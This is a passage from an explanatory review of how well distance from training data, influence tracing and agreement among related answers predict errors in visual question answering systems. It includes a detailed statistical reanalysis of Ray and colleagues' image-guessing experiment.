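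Depending on the model, between 41 and 95 percent of the errors matched the answer for typical anatomy. For hands with extra fingers, the models answered "5" in 74 percent of cases, and for people whose kidneys had fused into one, they answered "2" in 96 percent. Size made little difference in the Qwen3-VL family, where the smallest model scored 25.0 percent on rare anatomy and the largest, with more than 100 times as many parameters, scored 25.9 percent. The test included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

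Mayer and colleagues also compared image embeddings. Typical and rare images differed less from each other than images of different body regions did. A search for the neighbours of a six-fingered hand would therefore probably return ordinary hands with the answer "5". This evidence is indirect because the distances are between test images, not between test images and training data. Mayer and colleagues also pooled each embedding over the whole picture, which can obscure a detail as small as an extra finger.

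The test images came from public sources, so some models may have seen some of them in training. For those images, the nearest training example would have been the test image itself, at a distance of zero, so a distance check would have missed every wrong answer about them. The models also rarely answered "Unsure" when Mayer and colleagues gave them that option, doing so for 2.5 percent of the rare images and 3.1 percent of the typical ones.

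A model may even represent the unusual detail, such as the cones being green, and still answer "orange". In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used small probes to look for the relevant object and its true colour, material or shape in the internal layers of two vision-language models, LLaVA and Qwen. They estimate that the evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 percent. They did not measure how unfamiliar the images were, though, and models may well fail to use such evidence more often on unfamiliar images.

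### Distance from a reference set

Current methods often replace the full training data with a smaller reference set. For language models that handle only text, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a score based on the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)),

where e is the embedding of a question together with the model's answer, μ is the average embedding in the reference set, and Σ describes how the embeddings spread around that average. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the reference examples hardly vary. One variant subtracts the distance from a broad, general collection of text, so that the score reflects what is new to the task and not what is rare everywhere.

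A single average suits VQA less well because questions about cones, kitchens and horses have no natural centre. An ordinary question about cones could be far from the average even when many nearly identical training questions are close to it.

*Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) uses nearest neighbours in a model that takes both images and text. While the model writes normally, the method collects a bank of its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each step. A new state's score is its average distance from the k nearest states in the bank. The method sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the bank, say 5 percent, scores as abnormal. This fixes in advance how often normal writing will trigger the check, which the 2016 study left open.

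The bank needs no training data, but it contains the model's ordinary mistakes as well as its correct answers. If a model routinely calls cones orange whatever their colour, the hidden states behind that mistake count as normal. A high score shows that the model is in an unusual state, but its answer may still be right.

Hidden states do contain some information about errors. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes training a predictor to recognise wrong answers from the hidden states of two text models. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5. Unlike the share of mistakes caught, AUROC takes false alarms into account.

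Adding hidden states to a predictor that already used the models' outputs raised AUROC by 0.0289 and 0.0596 on multiple-choice questions. On a second task, where the outputs alone gave a nearly perfect score, the gains were 0.0016 and 0.0040. Distance from the nearest training examples would probably add less, because it isn't fitted to examples of right and wrong answers.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

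Yao and colleagues estimate the influence of training examples instead of their distance. For each task, they fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Gemma model, both with about 2 billion parameters, and searched that task's training data for the examples that had influenced a given answer. To save computation, the method first shortlists examples by gradient similarity, so it cannot find influential examples that the shortlist leaves out.

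In a comparison of one correct and one incorrect answer on GQA, the influential examples for the correct answer matched the relevant part of the picture. Those for the incorrect answer matched a conspicuous part of the picture that fit the mistake. A user might take those examples as confirmation, as with the orange cones. Because only two answers were compared, how often this happens is unknown.

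The image strongly affected which training examples counted as influential. Yao and colleagues ranked the examples with and without the image, for two models on three datasets. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from −0.797 to −0.564, so examples near the top with the image tended to be near the bottom without it. A search that matches only the wording of the question is therefore unlikely to find the examples that influenced the answer.

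The rankings also depend on how they are calculated. With one way of handling the curvature matrix, the top ten examples after 10 steps of calculation included none of the top ten after 160. Yao and colleagues rejected that method for one that closely matched exact curvature in small tests, but they did not check their results by retraining the models. They also rank examples by the size of their influence and ignore its sign, so an example that pushed the model away from its answer can still top the list.

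### When the training data are out of reach

Even this method covers only part of what a model has learned. Yao and colleagues' Gemma model scored 40.2 percent on GQA before fine-tuning and 59.1 percent afterwards. Much of its ability therefore came from earlier training data, which the search did not include. A model with 2 billion parameters nearly reached the limit of their single graphics processor, and the largest models are many times that size.

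When a company does not disclose its training data, outsiders cannot retrieve a model's nearest training examples. They can retrieve recorded examples from a public dataset such as VQA v2, but then distance measures how much the user's case differs from the examples in that dataset. A chest X-ray would be far from everything in VQA v2, even if the model had trained on thousands of X-rays. The nearest recorded example could still help a user who can compare the two pictures, but its distance would be a poor guide to whether the model can handle the case.

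Full access to web-scale training data might not make distance much more useful either. As a training set grows, fewer everyday questions lie far from all of its examples, so large distances would become rare and most errors would occur on questions with close neighbours.

Other methods look for signs of error in the answer itself. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) reports that even strong VQA models often guess with high confidence, so the model's own confidence is not enough. *SIEVES* (2026) describes a system in which the model crops out the part of the image its answer depends on. A separate scorer estimates whether the crop shows the right region and whether the answer fits it, and the system can decline to answer if the combined score is low. With the green cones, the scorer would compare "orange" with a crop of the cones in the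 user's photograph, so it might catch the mistake if it did not share the model's bias toward calling cones orange.

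## Does agreement among related answers predict errors?

A user can check whether the system's answers to several questions about the same photograph are consistent. Contradictions give some warning of errors, but figures from two studies imply that many wrong answers agreed with the system's other answers (42 percent in one study and 47 percent in the other), and that 28 percent of right answers conflicted with at least one other answer.

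### What a contradiction proves

Coherence is how well the answers to related questions fit with one another and with the original answer. If answers contradict each other, as with the red and yellow hydrant, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which, so the original may still be right.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) raises this objection to earlier consistency tests. In its benchmark, a model counts the coloured blocks in a scene, and the counts determine the answers to some of the other questions. When a fine-tuned model received its own correct counts as text, it answered one of those other questions almost perfectly. When it answered the same question from the picture, its answer often disagreed with its counts. The model could do the reasoning, but it had read the picture differently for the two questions.

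Agreement among related answers is much weaker evidence than contradiction, because one mistake can produce several consistent answers. Suppose a system mistakes a bathtub for a toilet. It answers "toilet" to "What is the white object?", "yes" to "Is there a toilet?", "no" to "Is there a bathtub?" and "bathroom" to "What room is this?". These answers are consistent, and the last is correct, so only a user who can see the bathtub would notice the error. Ray and colleagues describe a photograph in which their classifier probably mistook a bathtub or a sink for a toilet.

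Taking the majority answer doesn't solve the problem either, because the related answers are not independent. One model produced them all from one picture. If four answers suggest a toilet and one suggests a bathtub, the same misreading may have caused all four toilet answers.

### The correlations of 0.37 and 0.33

Ray and colleagues measured the correlation between the quality of explanations and the quality of answers. Three crowd workers rated each explanation on a five-step scale from "exactly on-point" to "completely wrong", and workers also rated the answers as correct, somewhat correct or completely wrong. The correlation was 0.37 for related questions and 0.33 for attention heatmaps.

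The raters could see the image, so they judged whether the related answers were correct and relevant as well as whether they fitted together. They could mark down the bathtub answers for being false even though those answers are coherent, which would strengthen the correlation. The correlation with coherence alone is therefore probably below 0.37.

The gap between the two figures is also small. Ray and colleagues call related questions a "slightly better indicator" than heatmaps. By a standard calculation for independent samples, a gap this size would need about 3,700 rated explanations of each kind to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

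Human judgement seems to matter, at least for heatmaps. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) tests whether the spatial pattern of a model's attention predicts correct answers without anyone judging it. In three vision-language models, the best attention measure explained between 0.7 and 8 percent of the variation in correctness, and a trained classifier reached only 52 to 55 percent accuracy. A correlation of 0.33 would explain about 11 percent. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differ, but a person who checks whether the bright area covers the right object may add information that the heatmap alone lacks.

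### What a correlation of 0.37 would mean for a user

The following table uses invented numbers, chosen to give roughly the correlation that Ray and colleagues found. It covers 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right.

| Invented example | Related answers coherent | Related answers incoherent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Answer wrong | 130 | 270 | 400 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

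For a table with two rows and two columns, the correlation is

φ = (420 × 270 − 180 × 130) / √(600 × 400 × 550 × 450) ≈ 0.37.

Before looking at the related answers, the user has a 60 percent chance of being right to accept. If the related answers are coherent, the chance rises to 420 out of 550, or 76 percent. If they are incoherent, it falls to 180 out of 450, or 40 percent. The same result follows from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

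odds(right | coherent) = odds(right) × P(coherent | right) / P(coherent | wrong).

Here the odds that an answer is right start at 600 to 400, or 1.5. About 70 percent of right answers are coherent, compared with 32.5 percent of wrong ones, so coherence multiplies the odds by about 2.15. If wrong answers were coherent as often as right ones, the multiplier would be 1 and coherence would not help predict whether an answer is right.

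A user who accepts every coherent answer and rejects the rest judges 690 cases correctly, compared with 600 for a user who accepts everything. She catches 270 of the 400 errors, but she accepts the other 130 and rejects 180 right answers. With the same totals and a correlation of 0.33, she would judge about 670 cases correctly, so related questions and heatmaps would differ by about 20 decisions in 1,000.

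### Contradictions around right answers

The first quantity a user needs is how often a right answer comes with a contradictory one. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, provide it for three VQA classifiers. They wrote rules that turn a question and its answer into new yes/no questions whose answers follow from the original. For example, if the answer to "What room is this?" is "bathroom", the rules produce:

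- an equivalent question, "Is this a bathroom?", with the answer "yes";
- a necessary condition, "Is there a bathroom in the picture?", with the answer "yes";
- an exclusion, "Is this a kitchen?", with the answer "no".

To check that the answers followed, Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers the original question and answer without the image. The workers answered 99 percent of the implied questions, and 97 percent of those answers were correct. The researchers then counted how often each classifier answered the implied questions correctly when it had answered the original question correctly.

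| Share answered correctly (%) | SAAA | Count | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 61.5 | 65.2 | 64.5 |
| Implied: equivalent | 76.6 | 81.2 | 73.1 |
| Implied: necessary condition | 90.2 | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| Implied: exclusion | 42.3 | 42.8 | 50.4 |
| Implied: average | 72.7 | 75.0 | 72.5 |

Every original answer was correct, so each failure is a false alarm for someone who treats contradictions as signs of error. On average, at least a quarter of the implied questions produced a false alarm, and about half or more of the exclusions did. If failures were independent and each implied question had a 25 percent chance of failure, a user who saw five implied questions per answer would find at least one contradiction beside 76 percent of correct answers. Failures about the same image probably cluster, so the true share may be lower.

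In one of their examples, a classifier correctly answered "1" to "How many birds?" but then answered "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" and "no" to "Are there any birds?". A user who trusted the majority would have rejected the only correct answer.

Questions like "Are there 2 birds?", which ask about one more than the true number, were especially difficult. The three classifiers answered 22 to 35 percent of them correctly, while guessing would have scored 50 percent. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the training data was responsible, because numbers appeared in 12.3 percent of its answers but only 0.3 percent of its questions. A contradiction may therefore mean only that the related question has an unfamiliar form.

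### Errors that related answers share

The second quantity is how often a wrong answer comes with answers that agree with it. In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) report results that allow an estimate, though they did not set out to measure this. They took questions that require some reasoning, such as "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", and asked crowd workers for simpler questions about what is visible, such as "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?". They tested Pythia, a leading classifier of 2018, on both. The table gives the percentage of question pairs with each outcome.

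| Pythia | Simpler question right | Simpler question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main question right | 50.05 | 19.73 |
| Main question wrong | 17.40 | 12.83 |

Suppose the bananas are yellow and ripe. If Pythia gets both questions wrong, its answers are "green" and "not ripe", which are consistent, but if it gets only one wrong, its answers conflict. Treating all the pairs this way is a simplification, since two wrong answers need not agree and one visible fact does not always determine the answer to the main question. The simpler questions were still relevant to the main ones. When other workers saw these questions and their answers but not the image, most of them answered correctly on 89.3 percent of the main questions.

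On this reading, 42 percent of Pythia's wrong main answers were consistent with the simpler answer paired with them, and 28 percent of its right main answers were inconsistent with theirs. The main answer was right 70 percent of the time overall, 80 percent when the two answers were consistent, and 53 percent when they were not. The correlation between consistency and a correct main answer is 0.28.

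A user who accepted only coherent answers would judge 67.5 percent of these cases correctly, slightly fewer than the 69.8 percent she would get by accepting every answer. The rule would still reject 58 percent of the wrong answers, so it could be useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. In the invented table, the rule did better than accepting every answer, mainly because the system was less accurate and coherence was a somewhat stronger signal of correctness.

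In *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019) grouped questions into sets, each about one visual fact. A program generated some sets using logical rules, and crowd workers wrote others that need common sense, such as whether there is pepperoni on a vegetarian pizza. A standard classifier answered 70.34 percent of the logical questions and 60.03 percent of the common-sense questions correctly, but it got every question right in only 36.25 percent of the logical sets and 26.13 percent of the common-sense sets.

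The paper calls this last measure "perfect consistency", but it requires correct answers, so a set of wrong answers that agree with each other counts as a failure. The common-sense figure suggests that mistakes cluster. If mistakes were independent, with about 3.5 questions per set, the classifier would have got roughly 17 percent of the sets entirely right.

Judging coherence can be difficult. The same paper describes a program that classifies two question-answer pairs as consistent, inconsistent or unrelated. It was right 90 percent of the time on the logical sets but only 64 percent once the test included common-sense questions, where random guessing would score 33 percent. A current language model would probably do better, but a user who relied on such a program would be exposed to its mistakes as well as the VQA system's.

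### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can train a model to contradict itself less. This may make contradictions a more useful warning of errors if the training removes those around right answers, but a less useful one if the model also learns to give related answers that agree with its mistakes.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained Pythia on the simpler questions and encouraged it to attend to the same parts of the image for both questions in a pair. Accuracy on the main questions rose only from 69.61 to 69.88 percent. But the share of wrong main answers with a consistent simpler answer fell from 42 to 35 percent, and the share of right ones with an inconsistent simpler answer fell from 28 to 23 percent. After this training, accepting a main answer only when the simpler answer was consistent with it would be the right decision in 73 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for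 accepting every answer. The training seems to have improved the model's recognition of what was visible, so when its main answer was wrong, it more often gave a correct simpler answer that conflicted with it.

Ribeiro and colleagues added their generated questions to the training data. Consistency on questions of the same types rose from 72–75 percent to 94–95 percent, with almost no change in accuracy. On implied questions written by people, consistency rose only from 72–74 percent to 76–78 percent. The models had mostly learned the patterns in the added questions. These figures again cover only cases where the original answer was correct, so they do not show whether wrong answers also became more consistent.

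A model trained for consistency can give answers that agree with each other but are all wrong. In an example from *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, such a model was asked about a small child. It answered "large" when asked the child's size, "no" when asked whether the child was small, and "yes" when asked whether the child was large. A user who couldn't see the child could not tell from these answers that they were wrong.

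Vision-language models still contradict themselves, especially on hard questions. *VisualOverload* (2025), a benchmark of crowded scenes, measured how often pairs of answers were logically consistent. The average fell from 83.3 percent on questions about the scene as a whole to 60.6 percent on reasoning questions, and some models dropped to about the level of random guessing. Contradictions on the harder questions may therefore reflect guesswork. If so, even agreement between two answers is weak evidence that they are correct. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) reports similar contradictions in a small Qwen model, for example over the time on a clock or whether a player has reached a base. It finds them most likely when the answer depends on several subtle cues.

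### Agreement across generated questions

Rephrasing the question makes agreement easier to check, because the answer should stay the same. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, use this to decide when a model should decline to answer. Their method needs no access to the model's internals:

1. The VQA model answers the user's question.
2. A second, often smaller, model sees the image and that answer, and generates up to five questions to which the answer might apply.
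3. The VQA model answers the generated questions.
4. The consistency score is the share of these answers that match the original.

Khan and Fu call the generated questions rephrasings, but admit that many are not. For a surfing photograph and the answer "water", the generator produced "what is the man surfing on?" and "where is the surfboard?". Because the generator starts from the predicted answer, a wrong prediction may lead it to produce questions that fit the mistake. A search query that contains the predicted answer could have a similar effect.

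Coverage is the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate below a limit, starting with those it is most confident about. On OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that need outside knowledge, the model BLIP could cover 25 percent of questions at a 20 percent error rate. Among questions for which all five generated questions received the original answer, it could cover 44 percent.

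This improvement is smaller than it looks because only about 40 percent of the questions had five agreeing answers, and 44 percent of those is about 18 percent of the whole dataset. A system that required full agreement would therefore answer fewer questions at that error rate than one that used confidence alone. If BLIP had answered every question that had full agreement, 40 to 45 percent of its answers would have been wrong.

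The method also helped little on AdVQA, a dataset of questions that people wrote to fool VQA models. At a 40 percent error rate, full agreement raised coverage from 51 to 53 percent, but at a 30 percent error rate it lowered coverage from 9 to 4 percent. Khan and Fu found, however, that agreement and confidence rank answers differently and that some confident mistakes had low consistency, so agreement can add information to the model's own confidence.

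### Stable mistakes in a vision-language model

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested whether answers change when the question or image changes. A language model wrote ten rephrasings of each question and translated it into 11 languages. The researchers also changed each image in 27 ways, such as shifting it by a few pixels, cropping the edges, rotating it by 30 degrees or adding a line of distracting text. They called an answer stable only if it never changed.

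The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, where each question comes with two photographs that require different answers. The model's overall accuracy was 78.7 percent. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published figures.

| Test | Stable answers (%) | Accuracy of stable answers (%) | Wrong answers that were stable (%) | Right answers that were unstable (%) |
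|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 67 | 85 | 47 | 28 |
| Image changes | 71 | 88 | 40 | 21 |
| Translation | 61 | 87 | 37 | 33 |
| Rephrasing and image changes | 55 | 89 | 28 | 38 |
| All three | 43 | 91 | 18 | 50 |

The model repeated nearly half of its mistakes across all ten rephrasings. About two-thirds of the answers that changed were right, so treating every change as an error would produce more false alarms than correct warnings. Changing the image detected more mistakes than rephrasing the question did, and a smaller share of its warnings were false alarms, perhaps because a rephrased question leaves the model with the same picture to misread. Combining the tests left fewer mistakes undetected but also rejected half of the right answers.

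Rosenfeld and colleagues also used the stability of smaller, openly available models to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. Their predictor identified 40 percent of Gemini's right answers, and 92 percent of the answers it approved were correct. At the same precision, a predictor using Gemini's own confidence identified 21 percent. Since Gemini's overall accuracy was 82 percent, the stability predictor would have approved about 16 percent of Gemini's mistakes. Other models can therefore help identify hard questions. All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, for which the proportions may differ.

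### Why more rephrasings cannot catch every error

Some mistakes persist however many times the user rephrases the question. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) explains why, using questions about charts. Suppose a bar shows 40 and a model always reads bars 10 too high. It will answer "50" even if someone rewords the question or redraws the chart in other colours.

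Changing the data gives a better test. If the researcher doubles every value in the chart, the correct answer doubles too, so a model that reads charts correctly should go from 50 to 100. This model reads 80 plus 10 and answers "90", which reveals the mistake without anyone having to know the correct answer. In general, an edit misses a systematic error when

e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)),

where a is the correct answer, φ is the change that the edit should cause in it, and e turns the correct answer into the model's reading. For rewording, φ leaves the answer unchanged, so the two sides are always equal and every systematic error escapes.

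Doubling the data also misses some errors. If the correct value is 40, a model that reads every value 50 percent too high answers "60" for the original chart and "120" for the doubled one, so its answers are consistent but wrong. Adding 10 to the data reveals the error, because a consistent answer would be 70 and the model answers "75". Khanbayov and Kurban prove that one scaling edit and one addition together detect every error that multiplies the correct value by a constant, adds a constant, or does both.

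Khanbayov and Kurban tested the idea on 900 questions about computer-generated charts. In 97 cases (10.8 percent), Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer was wrong but mostly unchanged across eight redrawings. They set each error signal to flag 14 percent of right answers. Data edits then flagged 53.6 percent of the 97 stable mistakes, compared with 25.8 percent for the probability the model assigned to its answer. A method that combined rewording with redrawing flagged none in a sample of ten. Agreement was still somewhat useful across all the answers, with an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.881 for data edits.

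Confusing the toilet with the bathtub is closer to another error in their analysis, in which a model mixes up labels. If a model always confuses two labels with each other, swapping them does not expose the error, because the model makes the matching mistake after the swap. In 150 charts with six labels, swapping two labels flagged 5.3 percent of cases, while rotating all the labels by one place flagged 44.0 percent.

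A photograph has no underlying data table to edit, so these tests don't apply to it directly. Related questions can cover different facts, so they have more chances than rephrasings to expose a mistake. But "Is there a toilet?" and "Is there a bathtub?" won't expose the mistake if the system consistently mistakes bathtubs for toilets. A question about a detail the misreading didn't affect, such as "Is there a tap above the white object?", has a better chance if the system answers from the picture and not from what is usually found beside a toilet.

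## The image-guessing experiment with related questions and answers

Ray and colleagues tested how people use a VQA system's related answers with a game in which a player questions the system about a secret photograph and then guesses which photograph it is. Players won more often when they saw related questions. The published gain is 10.33 percentage points, but comparing the same workers with and without related questions gives a gain of only 6 or 7 points. A player can also win without noticing that an answer was wrong, so the game only indirectly tests whether related questions expose errors.

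### How the game works

Ray and colleagues call the game Explanation-assisted GuessWhich, or ExAG. It is a visual version of Twenty Questions:

1. A program picks a secret image at random from a pool of 1,500 and adds several similar images as distractors.
2. The player sees all the images, without knowing which one is secret, and types a question about the secret one.
3. The VQA system answers the question from the secret image. In some games the player also sees an explanation.
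4. The player asks another question or makes a guess.

The program measures similarity by the distance between embeddings from VGG16, an image-recognition network. A correct guess scores

P = P₀ − Σᵢ pᵢ,

where P₀ is the number of points at the start and pᵢ is the cost of the i-th question. A wrong guess scores zero. The player wins by choosing the secret image with points left.

The system often answers wrongly, so players must decide how much to trust each answer. In one example, it answers "5" to "How many people?". One image obviously matches, but the explanations suggest that the system probably miscounts the people in another image as five. A player who notices this has a reason to ask another question before guessing.

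### The toilet and the sink

Ray and colleagues illustrate the game with a round in which the player had five images and the system's answer indicated a toilet. The fourth image had the most prominent toilet, so it was the obvious guess. However, the related answers for the fifth image suggested that the system had also detected a toilet there, probably because it mistook a bathtub or sink for one. The player asked "is there a sink?" and then correctly chose the fifth image.

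The related answers helped here because they repeated the system's mistake. Such agreement could mislead someone judging a single answer, but the player had to work out which of the five images could have led to the answer "toilet". If all the images are equally likely at the start, the chance that image j is the secret one is

P(image j | answer) = P(answer | image j) / Σₖ P(answer | image k),

where the sum runs over all the images on display.

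As a hypothetical example, suppose the player thinks the system would answer "toilet" for the fourth image with probability 0.9, for the fifth with probability 0.05, and never for the others. The fourth image then has a 95 percent chance of being the secret one. If the related answers raise the player's estimate for the fifth image to 0.8, the fourth image's chance falls to 53 percent, and another question is clearly worth a point. The player only needs to know that the system is likely to answer "toilet" for the fifth image, whether or not that image contains one.

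The round is a single example, and the related questions may not fully explain the player's success. The player also saw heatmaps, according to the first preprint by Ray and colleagues.

### When players chose whether to see explanations

In the voluntary setting, about 60 people in six teams competed for a cash prize, which went to the team that won the most games in a fixed time. Each game had 20 images. A question reduced the score by one point, and an explanation reduced it by two more.

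The teams played 206 games and won 43 percent of them. They won 47 percent of the games in which they asked for at least one explanation and 28 percent of the rest. The first preprint by Ray and colleagues gives the counts as 75 wins in 157 games and 14 wins in 49. The difference in win rates is statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the players decided which games had explanations, so something other than the explanations may have caused it.

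Practice is one possible reason for the 19-point gap in win rate between games with and without explanations. Players used explanations in 61.2 percent of the first 103 games and 91.3 percent of the last 103, so 40 of the 49 games without explanations took place in the first half, when the players were less experienced. Practice is unlikely to account for the whole gap, since the win rate would have had to rise from about 20 percent in the first half to 66 percent in the second. A more plausible rise of 15 points would account for about 6 of the 19 points.

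The teams may also have differed in skill, and better teams may have asked for explanations more often. Game length could matter too, because a player who was short of time and guessed after one question could request an explanation only once and probably had a poor chance of picking the right image out of 20.

Even if the explanations did cause the gain, this setting could not show that related questions were responsible. A player who spent points on an explanation received heatmaps for all 20 images, a list of objects and scenes that the system associated with the secret image, and related questions with answers about the secret image. The related answers also gave the player extra clues. Asking five more questions would normally have used five points, but an explanation provided five more answers for two points. A player could therefore have used these answers to narrow down the images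 without considering whether the original answer was right.

Players' growing use of explanations shows that they thought the explanations were worth the time and points. Ray and colleagues treat the results from this setting as preliminary evidence and base the rest of their analysis on a more controlled setting.

### The controlled setting

For the controlled setting, Ray and colleagues recruited 69 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They randomly assigned explanation types to groups of workers. One group saw related questions, one saw heatmaps, one saw both, and a control group saw no explanations. Together the workers played 1,469 games.

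Each game now had five images, which were more alike than before to keep the game difficult. Guessing at random would win 20 percent of the time. Players started with ten points and lost one point for each question they asked.

Players in the explanation groups saw explanations for all five images. With five related questions per image, they could have up to 25 related answers to read after each question. These answers no longer directly revealed information about the secret image, because players did not know which set belonged to it. They had to work out which image's related answers best fitted the system's answer.

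Ray and colleagues told each worker to play at least four sessions of five games. In the explanation groups, the first and third sessions had no explanations, and the second and fourth did. The table gives the win rates in percent, and the last column gives the published gain in percentage points.

| Group | With explanations | Without, same group | First session only | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
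| Related questions | 71.48 | 64.54 | 65.45 | 10.33 |
| Heatmaps | 66.67 | 64.92 | 62.10 | 5.52 |
| Both | 69.03 | 63.25 | 63.75 | 7.88 |

Within each group, the win rate rose by 6.94 points with related questions, 1.75 with heatmaps and 5.78 with both. Adding heatmaps to related questions therefore brought no visible benefit, although the differences between groups may be due to chance.

### Where the 10.33 points come from

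The published gains all use the same baseline of 61.15 percent. This is the win rate in the first session for all the workers together, including the control group. For related questions, the calculation is

71.48 − 61.15 = 10.33.

The related-questions group had already done better than this baseline in its own first session, before it had seen any related questions. The published gain therefore has two parts:

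10.33 = (71.48 − 65.45) + (65.45 − 61.15) = 6.03 + 4.30.

The related questions cannot have caused the 4.30-point lead, because it existed before the workers saw them. The remaining 6.03 points are the group's gain over its own first session. The gain is 6.94 points if the baseline includes both of the group's sessions without explanations.

The control group lowered the shared baseline, which would be 63.85 percent without it. If the four groups were equally large, the control group must have won only about 53 percent of its first-session games, roughly ten points less than the other groups, although all the groups had played under the same conditions up to then. Ray and colleagues used the 63.85 percent baseline in their first preprint, which gave a gain of 7.63 points for related questions. The win rates did not change between the two versions, so the larger gain in the published paper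 comes entirely from the choice of baseline.

A shared baseline has some merit. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average, and a baseline from all 69 workers is less affected by luck than one from a single group. But if some workers are better at the game, a group that starts well will probably continue to do well, and comparing it with its own baseline removes that advantage.

Practice is another possible explanation for the gain, because each session with explanations came after one without. Ray and colleagues report that the control group showed no clear improvement over its sessions, but add that five games in a row may be too few to show one. Assuming the first and third sessions had equal numbers of games, the averages put the related-questions group's win rate at about 63.6 percent in the third session, down from 65.5 percent in the first. A steady practice effect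 would have raised it, so practice probably does not explain that group's gain. By the same estimate, the heatmap group's win rate without heatmaps rose from 62.1 to about 67.7 percent, slightly higher than its win rate with heatmaps.

### How certain the gain is

For related questions, Ray and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0019 alongside the gain of 10.33 points. They don't report a p-value for the gain within the group or the number of games each group played. If the groups were equally large, the related-questions group played about 184 games with related questions and 184 without. Treating the games as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the within-group gain that runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 16. The experiment may therefore have been too small to establish a gain from the within-group comparison alone.

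The games were not independent, however. On average, each worker played about 21, and a worker who is good at the game will tend to win many of them. If two games by the same worker have a correlation of ρ, then n games with m per worker carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent games. With 17 workers, ten games each and a correlation of 0.1, 170 games would count as about 89. This matters most when the comparison is between different people, as it is with the shared baseline. Comparing each worker's own games with and without explanations would remove differences in skill and could be more precise than the rough interval above, but it would need results for each worker.

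Ray and colleagues conclude that related questions helped most and found no significant effect for heatmaps alone, but they report no direct test between the two. One result can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them is small. With explanations, the two groups' win rates differed by 4.81 points. If we again assume equal groups and independent games, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

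The related-questions group was also 3.35 points ahead in the first session. Subtracting this lead reduces its advantage over heatmaps to 1.46 points, while comparing the 6.94-point and 1.75-point gains gives an advantage of 5.19 points. It is therefore plausible but uncertain that related questions help more than heatmaps, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the baseline.

The average score also rose, from 6.03 without related questions to 6.80 with them. Ray and colleagues infer that players needed fewer questions to find the image. But a lost game scores zero, so winning more often would raise the average by itself. Dividing each score by the win rate gives 9.51 points per win with related questions and 9.34 without, which means players asked about a sixth of a question less per win.

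These scores don't fit the stated rules, either. A player who asks at least one question can score at most 9, so with a win rate of 71.48 percent, the average should be at most 6.43. Perhaps the first question was free, or players kept some points when they lost.

### Good and bad explanations

After each answer, but before learning whether they had won, players rated how much the explanation had helped on a five-step scale from "helping a lot" to "completely confusing". Players won significantly more often when they gave the explanations the highest rating than when they had no explanations. When they gave lower ratings, their win rate was about the same as without explanations, or slightly lower. Among the explanations with the top rating, related questions shown alone helped most, while heatmaps alone helped only slightly.

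Players did not know which image was the secret one, so they could not check the explanations against it. Ray and colleagues therefore asked three other workers, who could see the secret image, to rate its explanations for correctness. Across all the explanation groups, correct explanations did not raise the win rate above that of games without explanations, but incorrect ones could lower it severely. The same was true of heatmaps alone and of heatmaps with related questions. Related questions alone did better. Few got the top rating for correctness, but the win rate was substantially higher when they were mostly right.

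Ray and colleagues suggest that an incorrect explanation makes players doubt a correct answer. This fits with the fact that VQA systems often contradict their own correct answers. If the system correctly answers "toilet" and then answers "no" to "Is this a bathroom?", the player may rule out the right image. A misleading answer about one of the other four images could also make the player lose, but the ratings covered only the secret image.

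In games without explanations, players won much less often as workers' ratings of the system's answers fell. When most answers were wrong, players won significantly more often in games with at least one correct explanation than in games with no explanations (p = 0.013). Ray and colleagues think the explanations helped players notice doubtful answers and ask further questions, some of which the system answered correctly.

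It is unclear whether related questions alone have this effect. In the first preprint, Ray and colleagues reported that the effect appeared only when players saw heatmaps and related questions together. They left this qualification out of the published paper, where they reported the result for explanations in general.

### Why sorting games by explanation quality is weaker evidence

Players were randomly assigned a type of explanation, but whether a particular explanation was good depended on the image, the question and the system, all of which could also affect whether the player won. For example, a clear photograph may lead to both good explanations and good answers, so the player would win more often even if the explanations had no effect.

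In the following invented example of 100 games, the explanations make no difference. Players win 80 percent of the easy games and 40 percent of the hard ones, and correct explanations are more common in easy games.

| Invented example | Easy games | Hard games | Wins | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | 40 | 10 | 36 | 72 |
| No correct explanation | 10 | 40 | 24 | 48 |
| All games | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

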